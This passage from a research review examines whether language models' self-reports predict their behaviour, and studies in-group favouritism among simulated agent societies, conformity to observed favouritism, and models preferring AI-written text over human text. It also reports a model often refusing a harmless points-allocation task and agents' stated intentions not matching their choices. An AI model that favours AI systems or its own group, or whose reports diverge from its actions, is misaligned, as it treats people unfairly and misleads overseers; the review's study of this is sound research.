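*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-reports of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behavior. In one task, a model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried rewards and others penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed an answer.

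Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the exception, at 82%. GPT-4o was at 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64%, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers then prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models rated themselves much more agreeable, but for the most part they gave in to users' opinions about as often as before. A prompted persona can therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour much.

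One objection is that Han and colleagues expected links found in people to hold for models. Agreeable people may give way in arguments, but there is no obvious reason why an agreeable assistant should. Two studies avoid this problem. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most leaned towards the impulsive choice in the scenarios.

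*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 100-item questionnaire about traits on which models are known to differ. The researchers compared the models' answers with ratings of the same traits that 151 people gave to 2,500 samples of the models' writing. Self-reports matched behaviour only for verbosity. The researchers also warn that self-reports can look valid when other language models judge the behaviour, even if human raters disagree.

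*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable. When a detailed questionnaire and the behavioural tasks were in the same session, self-reports predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. The Big Five predicted behaviour far less well under the same conditions. When the sessions were separate, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users, but hardly changed for honesty and an implicit-bias test.

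Within one conversation, a model may act in line with its earlier answers simply because they are in its prompt. The links between self-reports and behavior that hold across sessions are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that self-reports can provide some information about some traits.

### The case for valid scores

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues give the most thorough defence of questionnaires. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They made 1,250 versions of each by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the questions and five ways of listing the answers.

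The correlation between scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires was about zero for the base versions of Llama 2, but averaged 0.90 for GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM. In the latter two models, correlations between different traits were about 0.5 lower, so the traits were reasonably distinct. The scores were also related in the expected ways to those on 11 other questionnaires. For instance, more agreeable personas were less aggressive.

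Agreement between two questionnaires, however, is closer to reliability than to validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the methods are so similar. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this risk and also compared questionnaire answers with other writing by the models. They gave the largest model in each of four families 2,250 prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels, with phrases such as "extremely anxious". Each model answered the questionnaire and wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and a separate program rated the personality in the posts. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the post ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

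The prompts alone could explain most of this agreement. The level set in the prompt correlated with the personality in the posts at about 0.77 on average, and with the questionnaire at 0.80 or higher for nearly all models. If the two measures had only the prompt in common, their correlation would be the product of these figures, or about 0.62. With a questionnaire correlation of 0.90, it would be 0.69. The observed 0.67 is within this range, though the calculation is rough because the correlations come from different sets of prompts.

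The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can play an anxious person consistently across two tasks. It did not test whether the default assistant is anxious, because every prompt included a persona. The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim of validity to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

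Sühr and colleagues also used personas, so the disagreement between these studies is about how well models imitate the way traits go together in people. Sühr and colleagues suggest that a longer questionnaire or a better model could explain the more favourable results with Google's models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) also found that newer models did better. It reports that GPT and LLaMA models met most of its validity criteria, although LLaMA-2 failed on convergent validity.

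### Explicit and implicit bias

Asking people about prejudice has limits, so psychologists also use indirect tests. In the Implicit Association Test, people press keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant" presumably associates flowers with pleasantness. Researchers use the same method with social groups.

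Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this test for models. GPT-4 had done very well on explicit tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people was at fault, it said so 98% of the time. In the new test, the model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group names after each. In one list, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

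The score runs from −1 to 1. An invented example with AIs and humans shows how it works. If a model writes "AI" after six of eight positive words and two of eight negative ones, and "human" after the rest, its score in favour of AIs is

6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5

An unbiased model would score 0. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

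They also tested decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when it had to assign Ben and Julia to lead two workshops, one on management and one on weddings, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

These results don't necessarily mean the explicit answers hide a true attitude, because a model can answer "not enough information" in one test but has to pair every word with a group in the other. Bai and colleagues did find that a one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may have been following its own earlier answers. They had also designed the decisions to resemble the associations.

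Researchers also disagree about what the human test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a view, which has gained support over the past decade, that implicit bias reflects which words and ideas occur together in a person's surroundings and may not be a personal attitude. Simple programs that represent a word by the words that appear near it show similar biases, as text mimicry predicts, so a biased association score is poor evidence that a model identifies with a group.

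Apsel and Jones repeated the association test on newer models, with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. They used the 15 stereotypes on which the earlier study had found consistent bias. These are the average scores:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
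| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so the Claude result is better evidence that reasoning caused the change. Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear in bad contexts, such as "cause", or good ones, such as "restore". Reasoning had no significant effect on these associations in any of the models.

Reasoning therefore doesn't suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". Reasoning may make the models less biased, or it may only improve their scores on this test. A version of the test about AIs and humans would be worth running with and without reasoning. A large drop in measured bias with reasoning would suggest that the model treats favouritism between AIs and humans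 as something to avoid. No drop would be harder to interpret, because Gemini and Llama hardly changed even on race and gender.

### When one model answers a thousand times

The 195 questionnaires in the Italian study of European identity came from 195 students. A researcher can get as many from one model in a few minutes, but it is unclear how many respondents they represent. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each run draws a member, and they note that researchers have treated models both ways. The answer depends on what the researcher changes between runs.

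| What changes | What the spread of scores describes |
|---|---|
| Only the random choice of tokens | How settled one model's answer is |
| The wording of the questions | How much the answer depends on wording |
| The persona | How the model portrays different people |
| The model | How models differ from one another |

Bai and colleagues treated each prompt to GPT-4 as an "individual" when they linked associations to decisions, so their result describes how GPT-4's outputs are related within a conversation. Testing whether models with more biased associations also make more biased decisions requires a comparison across models.

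When two measures are correlated across models, the number of models matters far more than the number of runs. Suppose a bias questionnaire and a points task have a correlation of 0.15 across 12 models, each of which answered 1,000 times. If each model counts as one respondent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.67. With 25 models, it runs from about −0.26 to 0.51. A researcher who counted all 12,000 runs as respondents would report an interval from about 0.13 to 0.17, which is far too narrow. It would take about 170 independent models to distinguish a correlation of 0.15 from zero, and models that share a developer or training data are not fully independent.

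### What a valid measure of group identification would need

To adapt the 14-statement identification scale, a researcher must first decide who "I" and the group are. The simplest choice is the default assistant, with no persona in the prompt, as "I" and "AI systems" as the group. The researcher should reverse half of the statements so that a model that agrees with everything gets a middling score. To check for socially desirable answers, the researcher should present each statement alone in some conversations and alongside the others in the rest.

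The researcher also needs a second method that doesn't involve rating statements. To measure centrality, the importance of the group to the respondent, she could count how often a model mentions being an AI in tasks where this is relevant but nobody has asked. To measure solidarity, she could give the model chances to help another AI when doing so would set back its own task. She should run these tasks in separate conversations from the scale.

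Favouritism in dividing points would be a poor standard on its own, because even in people it is only weakly related to identification. She should also measure an unrelated trait by both methods, as in the tidiness example. The identification scale fails if it agrees more closely with a tidiness questionnaire than with the behavioural measures of identification.

Unlike Thurstone and Chave, researchers studying models can also create the groups that ought to differ. They can train matched models with and without stories about AIs siding with one another. A valid scale should distinguish between these models and predict whom each one favours in other tasks. Researchers should also give the scale to a base model that is continuing the diary of a robot loyal to its kind. A high score there would show that imitation alone can produce one, so a high score from an assistant would need support from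 its behaviour.

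## Do models favour an arbitrary group when favouring it costs them something?

Researchers can observe a model's behaviour in a simulation instead of asking it about itself. They run several copies of the model as separate agents, each with its own prompt and memory, and record how the agents treat one another. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran 360 such simulations with six fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion weights).

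Each simulation had 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon, and lasted 500 turns. On every turn the software gave one agent a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions, such as complimenting the partner, cooperating, criticising or making a neutral remark. Each agent's prompt showed its trust score for every other agent, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. A compliment raised the score by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral remark left it unchanged.

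Lee measured in-group bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. When the prompt hid the partner's label, the bias was within 0.008 of zero for all six models. When the prompt showed it, the bias ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. In one example, a Kappa agent described as "diplomatic and fair" met two partners, one Tilon and one Kappa, whom it trusted equally. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the other Kappa agent.

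When agents could see the labels, they gave more of their compliments and cooperation to their own group, but they did not criticise or gossip more. An auditor who only counted each kind of action would therefore have missed the bias.

The trust scores enlarge small differences in behaviour. They add up over the turns, and each compliment counts twice because it also raises the partner's trust in the agent. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs, so in 500 turns an agent approaches any given partner about 1.3 times on average, and the partner approaches the agent as often. Each trust score therefore has about 2.6 chances to rise. If agents compliment their own group 10 percentage points more often than the other group, the gap in trust should reach roughly

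2.6 × 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 0.04

Lee's own estimate, from a separate simulation with simple rule-following agents, is about three times as large: each percentage point of difference added about 0.012 to the trust bias. The results fit the smaller figure better. Llama complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often, which would give a trust bias of about 0.14 by Lee's estimate, but its measured bias was 0.033. The trust bias also depends on the rules and length of the simulation, and it was still growing at turn 500, so the difference in how often agents compliment each group is a better measure of the model.

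Lee compares the absence of bias when labels were hidden with self-categorization theory, which holds that a category must be prominent to affect people. But the agents had no other way of knowing who belonged to their group, so every explanation predicts this result.

The agents' stated reasons are more informative. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral remark with the words "Since we are from rival groups". The prompt had never mentioned a rivalry, so the model added it, presumably because two named groups in a story are usually rivals.

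In a third of the simulations, Lee limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. The limit did not increase the bias in any model, and Llama's fell from 0.033 to 0.009. Even with this limit, agents never had to give up anything of their own to cooperate or offer an alliance.

Lee's other 2026 paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, is closer to the original minimal group design. It reports that agents sorted into arbitrary groups favour their own in a single allocation. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out that these agents had never interacted with the peers they judged and gave up nothing by making the allocation. The same was true of every other published minimal group study of language models that Chen could find.

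### Separating the label from the history

Chen put agents into societies of eight, each with two groups whose arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, changed from one society to the next. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what the agent had given and received, and which group everyone belonged to. Each agent then made a series of decisions about two candidates, one from each group, with no memory of its earlier decisions in the series.

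In one version of the decision, the agent split ten points between the candidates and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the other, it could also keep points for itself, so giving points to a candidate left it with fewer. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models, with about 4,400 societies in all.

Favouritism is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate. Chen varied whether the agent saw the group labels and whether it saw the log, which gives two measures:

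label effect = favouritism (label, no history) − favouritism (no label, no history)

history effect = favouritism (label and history) − favouritism (label, no history)

The table gives both, in points out of ten, for some of the models.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
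| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With neither labels nor history, GPT-4.1 mini has no information about which candidate is in its group, so its favouritism should average about zero. If so, the label effect of 6.23 when giving is free means the model gives about 8.1 points to its own group and 1.9 to the other. Adding the history raises favouritism by only 0.42, to 6.65. In the costly version, the label alone produces 1.84 points of favouritism, and the history adds 3.77, for a total of 5.61. The totals are similar, but the label accounts for 94% of favouritism when giving is free and 33% when giving has a cost.

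This pattern was common. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a costless label effect above 3 points, and in all twelve the effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points when the models could keep points for themselves. The costly history effect was statistically positive in 13 of the 15 models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11. It also grew as the agents played more rounds, though Terra's had nearly reached its maximum after two. The small history effects in the costless version are partly a ceiling effect. If a model already gives nearly all the points to the in-group because of the label, as Terra does, the history can't add much.

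### How much of the change is arithmetic?

Some of the fall in the label effect comes from agents giving away fewer points. Suppose GPT-4.1 mini keeps four of its ten points, roughly what Chen found when testing variants of the prompt. If it divided the other six in the same proportions as before, its favouritism would be 6.23 × 0.6 ≈ 3.7 points. The observed figure is 1.84, so about 2.5 points of the fall would come from having fewer points to divide and the other 1.9 from dividing them more evenly.

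Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. A model that keeps 8.7 has only 1.3 to give, so its label effect can't exceed 1.3. With a history, most kept no more than 2.8, and this extra giving enlarges the history effect. If GPT-4.1 mini had given away all ten points in the same proportions as before, its favouritism would have risen from 1.84 to about 3.1. It rose to 5.61, so extra giving explains less than half of the increase. Even so, the share of the given points that goes to each group would be a fairer measure than the difference in points.

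The wording of the costless task also contributed. Between 54% and 58% of agents gave all ten points to one candidate. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence saying the agent would receive nothing either way, and to zero when Chen added the option of keeping points. Chen concludes that giving a model a costless choice between two groups encourages it to act out its membership, which amounts to adopting a prompted persona.

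The points exist only as text and a model has no use for them, so if it keeps them, it is presumably doing what a person in the same position would do. Text mimicry therefore also predicts that favouritism will fall when a model has to give up points to show it. In Turner's experiment, people still showed some favouritism when they could keep the rewards, and most of Chen's models likewise still showed a label effect of around two points.

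### Names, strangers and scripted histories

To test how the history affected favouritism, Chen hid the labels but kept the log and the agents' names. Favouritism often persisted, because the log showed who belonged to which group. Chen then gave the same two candidates new names that did not appear in the log, and favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.58 to 0.11.

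Chen takes this as evidence that favouritism without labels is recognition of individuals and not a lasting group bias. The claim about recognition is well supported, but the test shows only how the agents know whom to favour, not why they favour them.

Labels also let favouritism spread to agents the model had never dealt with. Chen introduced two strangers, one from each group, who appeared in the log only as having just joined. In the costly version, the history increased GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism towards the in-group stranger by 3.49 points, almost as much as towards familiar agents. The model had no favour to return to a stranger, so it must have used the group's past behaviour as a guide.

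Chen also replaced the real log of what the agents had seen their group do with scripted ones, and measured favouritism in the version where favouring the group meant giving something up, with the labels hidden and the names visible. In the last column's script, each group favoured itself overall, but the in-group candidate had always given the agent 0 to 2 points and the out-group candidate 8 to 10.

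| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy in-group candidate, generous out-group candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
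| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. We wouldn't expect this if the models were just writing nice things about "us" out of habit, or playing a character who is loyal to Blue whatever happens. When everyone had split evenly, favouritism was at most 1.6 points.

The last column shows whether the group's behaviour or an individual's record matters more when the two conflict. Eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest sided with the stingy member of their own group. Mid-sized models could side with either. With the labels visible, GPT-4.1 moved from −1.6 to a slight preference for its own group.

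This result also suggests another explanation for the reversals. If Blue agents favour Gold, they give little to their fellow Blues, including the agent under test. That agent may then give little to those individuals in return, regardless of what Blue agents usually do. The stronger models' choices plainly depend on how each individual has behaved. The experiment with strangers shows that personal reciprocity can't fully explain the history effect, but it used a live history. A reversed script followed by a choice between labelled strangers would more cleanly separate personal reciprocity from conformity to the group's usual behaviour.

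Two further scripts showed the agent either only its own past allocations, all favouring its group, or only everyone else's. GPT-4.1 showed 5.4 points of favouritism in the first case and 5.8 in the second. Conformity can't explain the first result, because the agent saw no one else's choices. That result may reflect a preference for consistency, or the model may simply be continuing the pattern in its prompt.

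### Models that begin by splitting evenly

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, showed almost no favouritism when shown only its own biased past (0.2 points) but a great deal when shown other agents' (5.0). This makes it the clearest case of conformity in the study, although it had at first seemed the fairest model. In societies made up of Astra agents, it split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies.

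Chen attributes this to early choices perpetuating themselves. Astra began by splitting evenly, so the log filled up with even splits, and each agent continued the pattern it saw. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the same. With most other models, the labels instead started a pattern of favouring one's own group. Agents in the first round have little except labels to go on, and if they favour their own group even slightly, later agents see this in the log and copy it. The label effect therefore matters more than its size in a single costly decision suggests.

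Testing Astra or Sonnet among copies of itself would show no in-group bias and would not reveal how it might behave after joining an already divided society.

Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group (−3.23) but hardly copied favouritism towards its own (0.83). Simple conformity would produce roughly equal effects in both directions. Chen attributes the difference to the model's built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Further training that discourages bias could be the cause, in which case the model's default character matters more here than the norm it observed. Opus also repaid a generous outsider, so it was responding to the history and not just splitting everything evenly.

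### Does the result survive rewording?

Chen ran both versions of the task with four prompts: the original, a plain-prose version, a compressed list, and one that said "team" instead of "group". When favouring the group required no sacrifice, the label effect changed by 3 to 5 points between prompts. The word "team" raised it to the maximum of 10 on GPT-5.4 and Terra. The contests that "team" suggests explain this more easily than attachment to a group does.

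The costly label effect was more stable, staying small on every model and in every wording, with a typical range of 1.2 points. The history effect was less stable in the smaller models. The plain-prose prompt cut it from 3.77 to −0.10 in GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in GPT-4o. The rise from 0.42 to 3.77 in GPT-4.1 mini therefore depended on how the prompt was written.

Nine stronger models had a history effect above 2 points in all four wordings. Chen makes the full claim about history only for these nine, and treats the effect sizes as uncertain by about 2 points. Other changes mattered less. On the models Chen retested, the results kept the same direction with new random societies and with less random token sampling.

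### When ratings and points disagree

At several points, Chen asked the agents to rate how strongly they identified with each group, from 1 to 7. Subtracting the out-group rating from the in-group rating gives a score from −6 to 6. If these ratings measured the cause of favouritism, favouritism should rise and fall with the score.

Models sometimes favoured an arbitrary group even when they lost something by doing so. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. The agent's identification rating went from strongly positive to negative on every OpenAI model, and on 12 of the 15 it also gave much less to members who had not taken part. Chen then tried to repair the damage in different societies. The table shows Terra's identification rating and its favouritism 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended.

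| What happened after the mistreatment | Identification rating | Favouritism towards own group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| The offenders apologised | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| The offenders returned the points | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group reprimanded the offenders | 1.6 | 9.3 |

Ratings and points rise in the same order here. A reprimand works best, as Chen's account predicts, because it shows what the whole group thinks of such behaviour.

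In other situations, the models' ratings and stated preferences did not match how they divided points. When a member of the group cheated, ratings fell on 12 of the 15 models, but favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than a point on 14 of them. When the other group mistreated Astra, its rating rose by 4.5 points, yet it still divided points evenly between strangers from the two groups. After some Terra agents moved to another group, most said they still preferred the old one, but the agents gave their points to the new group almost at once, even when the candidate from the old group was someone they knew.

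Agents' stated intentions were also unreliable. When the other group mistreated them, no GPT-4.1 or Astra agent said it would leave. But when Chen offered them a move to a neutral third group in exchange for giving up three points out of ten, all of them accepted.

These gaps are evidence against using a model's self-reports to predict its choices, but they are weaker evidence against identification, because identification and in-group bias are only weakly correlated in people too. Nobody has validated this rating for language models either. A score that changes after a story about betrayal may change only because the model can predict how a betrayed person would answer.

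### Is conformity a rival to identity?

Chen concludes that favouritism in these societies is conformity to observed behaviour "rather than an acquired identity". In self-categorization theory, however, people conform to a group's norms because they identify with the group. A Blue agent that identified with generous Blues would therefore be generous to Gold, and its favouritism would reverse as Chen observed.

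The scripted histories rule out a fixed preference for one's own group in this task, at least for arbitrary groups, but identification could still work through norms. Testing for that would require checking whose norms the agent copies. An agent that identifies with its group should follow its own group's example more than another group's, while an agent that only continues the pattern in the log should follow both.

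In Chen's first script, both groups favour themselves, so the two accounts predict the same result. A better script would show Blue agents splitting evenly and Gold agents favouring Gold. A Blue agent that follows only its own group would then split evenly, while one that imitates both groups would favour Blue somewhat. Giving the same log to an agent with no group would show how much pattern-copying happens without group membership.

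*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more to wrong answers from their own group, which is some evidence that the source matters. This would fit self-categorization theory, but a persona could also produce it, because a character the prompt places in a group might be expected to agree with the group's other members.

Agents changed sides quickly, which is harder to reconcile with a lasting attachment. After moving to a new group, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Similarly, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used false labels and found that agents responded to the model family named in the prompt rather than their partner's real one. People can also switch categories quickly when the situation changes, but they usually keep some older loyalties.

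Chen's groups have no past outside the log, and no agent carries its membership into another conversation. The experiments could therefore reveal a temporary identification of the kind Tajfel and Turner attributed to the Bristol boys, but not a lasting one. They also provide little evidence about groups a model really belongs to. A model that stops favouring Blue after reading ten lines of text might still favour AI systems in tasks that don't mention a group.

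### Could the agents be repeating a famous experiment?

Textbooks often describe minimal group experiments, so a model given two arbitrary groups and some points to divide may have learned the expected result. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection against a different experiment. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had pairs of agents choose words from a list, rewarding them when their choices matched and penalising them when they did not. The whole population came to use one word without central coordination.

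Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have reproduced the outcome of this well-known game from their training data, and that observers could not rule this out from behaviour alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that training data can affect such experiments. They maintain that researchers can still study how a population organises itself, and point to dynamics that differ from model to model.

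Chen offers the reversals as an answer to the objection. An agent reciting the textbook result would favour its own group, and would have no reason to switch after watching its own group favour the other one. This is a good answer to the narrow claim that the agents were repeating a memorised finding. It doesn't rule out text mimicry in a broader sense, because the training data also contains many descriptions of people who follow the crowd, repay kindness and punish meanness. A model that learned these patterns from text could produce every result in Chen's scripts.

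Disguising the experiment is another way to test for memorisation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, a minimal group task with either the familiar Klee and Kandinsky groups or fictional groups assigned by coin flip. In runs where the prompt named the study and the model had either no persona or an agreeable one, favouritism was about 0.22 to 0.25 with the familiar groups and 0.13 to 0.15 with the fictional ones, on a scale where 1 means giving everything to the in-group. The difference suggests that familiarity adds to the bias but doesn't account for all of it.

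However, the model often refused to divide the points. When it had no persona and the study was named, it refused 23.8% of the time for the familiar groups and 10.0% for the fictional ones. Favouritism scores cover only the runs in which it answered. If the model would have split the points evenly in the runs it refused, counting those runs would lower the familiar groups' score in that condition by nearly a quarter and the fictional groups' score by a tenth, which would narrow the gap. If it would have shown the most bias in those runs, counting them would widen the gap. A low bias score may therefore mean either that a model treats groups evenly or that it refused to answer whenever it might have shown bias.

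### What else can go wrong in a simulated society?

Zhou and colleagues have proposed the PIMMUR principles, a set of requirements for valid research on the collective behaviour of language models. According to Chen, they found that 90% of studies of language model societies break at least one. Breaking a principle doesn't make a particular finding false, but Chen also cites evidence that most of the reported collective effects vanish or reverse under proper controls. Similarly, in Chen's own results, a large label effect shrinks when the agent can keep the points.

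Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that a population may cooperate because its members share expectations, because cooperation benefits them, or because they copy one another. These causes can produce the same behaviour, but when something changes, the population responds differently depending on the cause. The researchers therefore recommend adding and removing possible mechanisms one at a time, and measuring what agents expect as well as what they do.

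They applied this approach to a public goods game with 12 agents in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received ten points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the four members. Each point contributed produced 1.6 points for the group but returned only 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 to the agent that gave it. A selfish agent would therefore contribute nothing, while the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

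In some runs the researchers privately asked agents what others typically contributed and what contribution was socially acceptable, then included the answers in later prompts. This alone raised contributions in all four models they tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 points. Adding group discussion or a choice of partners did not raise them consistently. So asking agents about a norm in order to measure it can also help create it. Chen avoided part of this problem by making each test decision in a separate call, without a record of the agent's earlier answers.

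Muralidharan and colleagues also distinguish what agents expect others to do from what they think members ought to do, and count both as part of a norm. In their experiment, each separately predicted later behaviour. Agents that contributed less than they considered acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round, and this effect was somewhat stronger than that of contributing less than was typical. Chen's scripts show that agents follow observed behaviour, but not that they think they ought to. Adding a statement to the log that most members disapprove of favouritism while continuing to practise it could test this.

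Even a sound measurement of one agent may not predict a population's behaviour well. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that the effect doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents. In Chen's study, the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini shrank from 5.95 points in societies of four to 3.49 in societies of 18, as the groups became harder to reconstruct from names.

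In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with a mathematical model of 100 agents that exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Agreement builds trust, and agents learn from those they trust. Some agents are biased and overestimate their agreement with members of their own group and underestimate it with outsiders. When the bias is weak or rare, the population can split into two camps unrelated to the group labels. With enough bias, the camps match the labels, and with still more, agents trust their own group regardless of what its members think.

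The simulated agents follow equations and are not language models. But Caticha and colleagues checked the equations against a language model, and its trust in a speaker moved in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 cases. Their results suggest that the number of biased agents matters as well as the strength of their bias, so tests of Astra or Sonnet would have to include societies in which some of the other agents are already biased.

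## Do models prefer AI-written text because they recognise it as their own?

The agents in Chen's societies could favour their own group only if a label, a name or a log showed them who belonged to it. A text can reveal its author without any of these. If AI prose has a recognisable style, a model comparing two product descriptions could favour the AI-written one, even though nobody has mentioned AIs.

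Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or AI text in general, above other text. Self-recognition is its ability to tell its own text from others' text. A model could have one without the other, just as someone can admire an old essay without remembering writing it.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between items described by a person and the same items described by an AI. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human descriptions came from an online shop, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia.

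GPT-4 reduced each seller's product description to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from that list so that both versions would draw on the same facts. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract. It was given a word limit because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For films, it received only the title and year, so its plot summary relied on what it had learned in training and may have contained different facts from Wikipedia's.

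The choosing model saw each pair in both orders and recommended one product, paper or film. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also made choices without knowing who had written each text.

| Text by | Item | Models chose the AI's version | People chose the AI's version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
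| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues count the whole 53-point gap between the models' choices and people's as bias, which makes human choices the standard of quality. That standard is debatable for products. If GPT-4's descriptions were exactly as good as the sellers', an impartial judge would choose them half the time, so 39 of the points would come from the models' preference for AI prose and 14 from people's preference for human prose. Six raters are also too few to establish what people in general prefer, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary.

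Many of the models also tended to choose whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Since each pair appeared in both orders, this can't create a preference for AI text, but it can hide one. Suppose a model takes the first text automatically in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% it judges the content and chooses the AI's version nine times out of ten. Its overall rate of choosing AI text is

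0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

which looks like a mild preference although the model has a strong one whenever it judges the content.

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, objected to describing this as discrimination by identity. Nobody told the models who had written the texts, so they may have been responding to a style, or to writing that really was more polished. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the shop descriptions and abstracts were mostly expert work, but accepted that the models might be reacting to stylistic regularities, which then lead them to rate the product more highly through a halo effect. A seller who writes without AI would suffer the same harm under either explanation.

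### The same test on CVs

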